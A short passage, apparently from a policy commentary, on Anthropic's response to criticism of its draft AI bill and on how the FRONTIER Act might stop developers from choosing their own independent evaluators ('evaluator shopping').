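Anthropic has partly accepted the criticism. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company would revise the draft to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said it was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The FRONTIER Act does not prevent this either, since very large developers would pick their own IVOs. A small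 change to the Act could prevent it by having the Commerce Department assign each developer a licensed IVO and bill the developer for the work.
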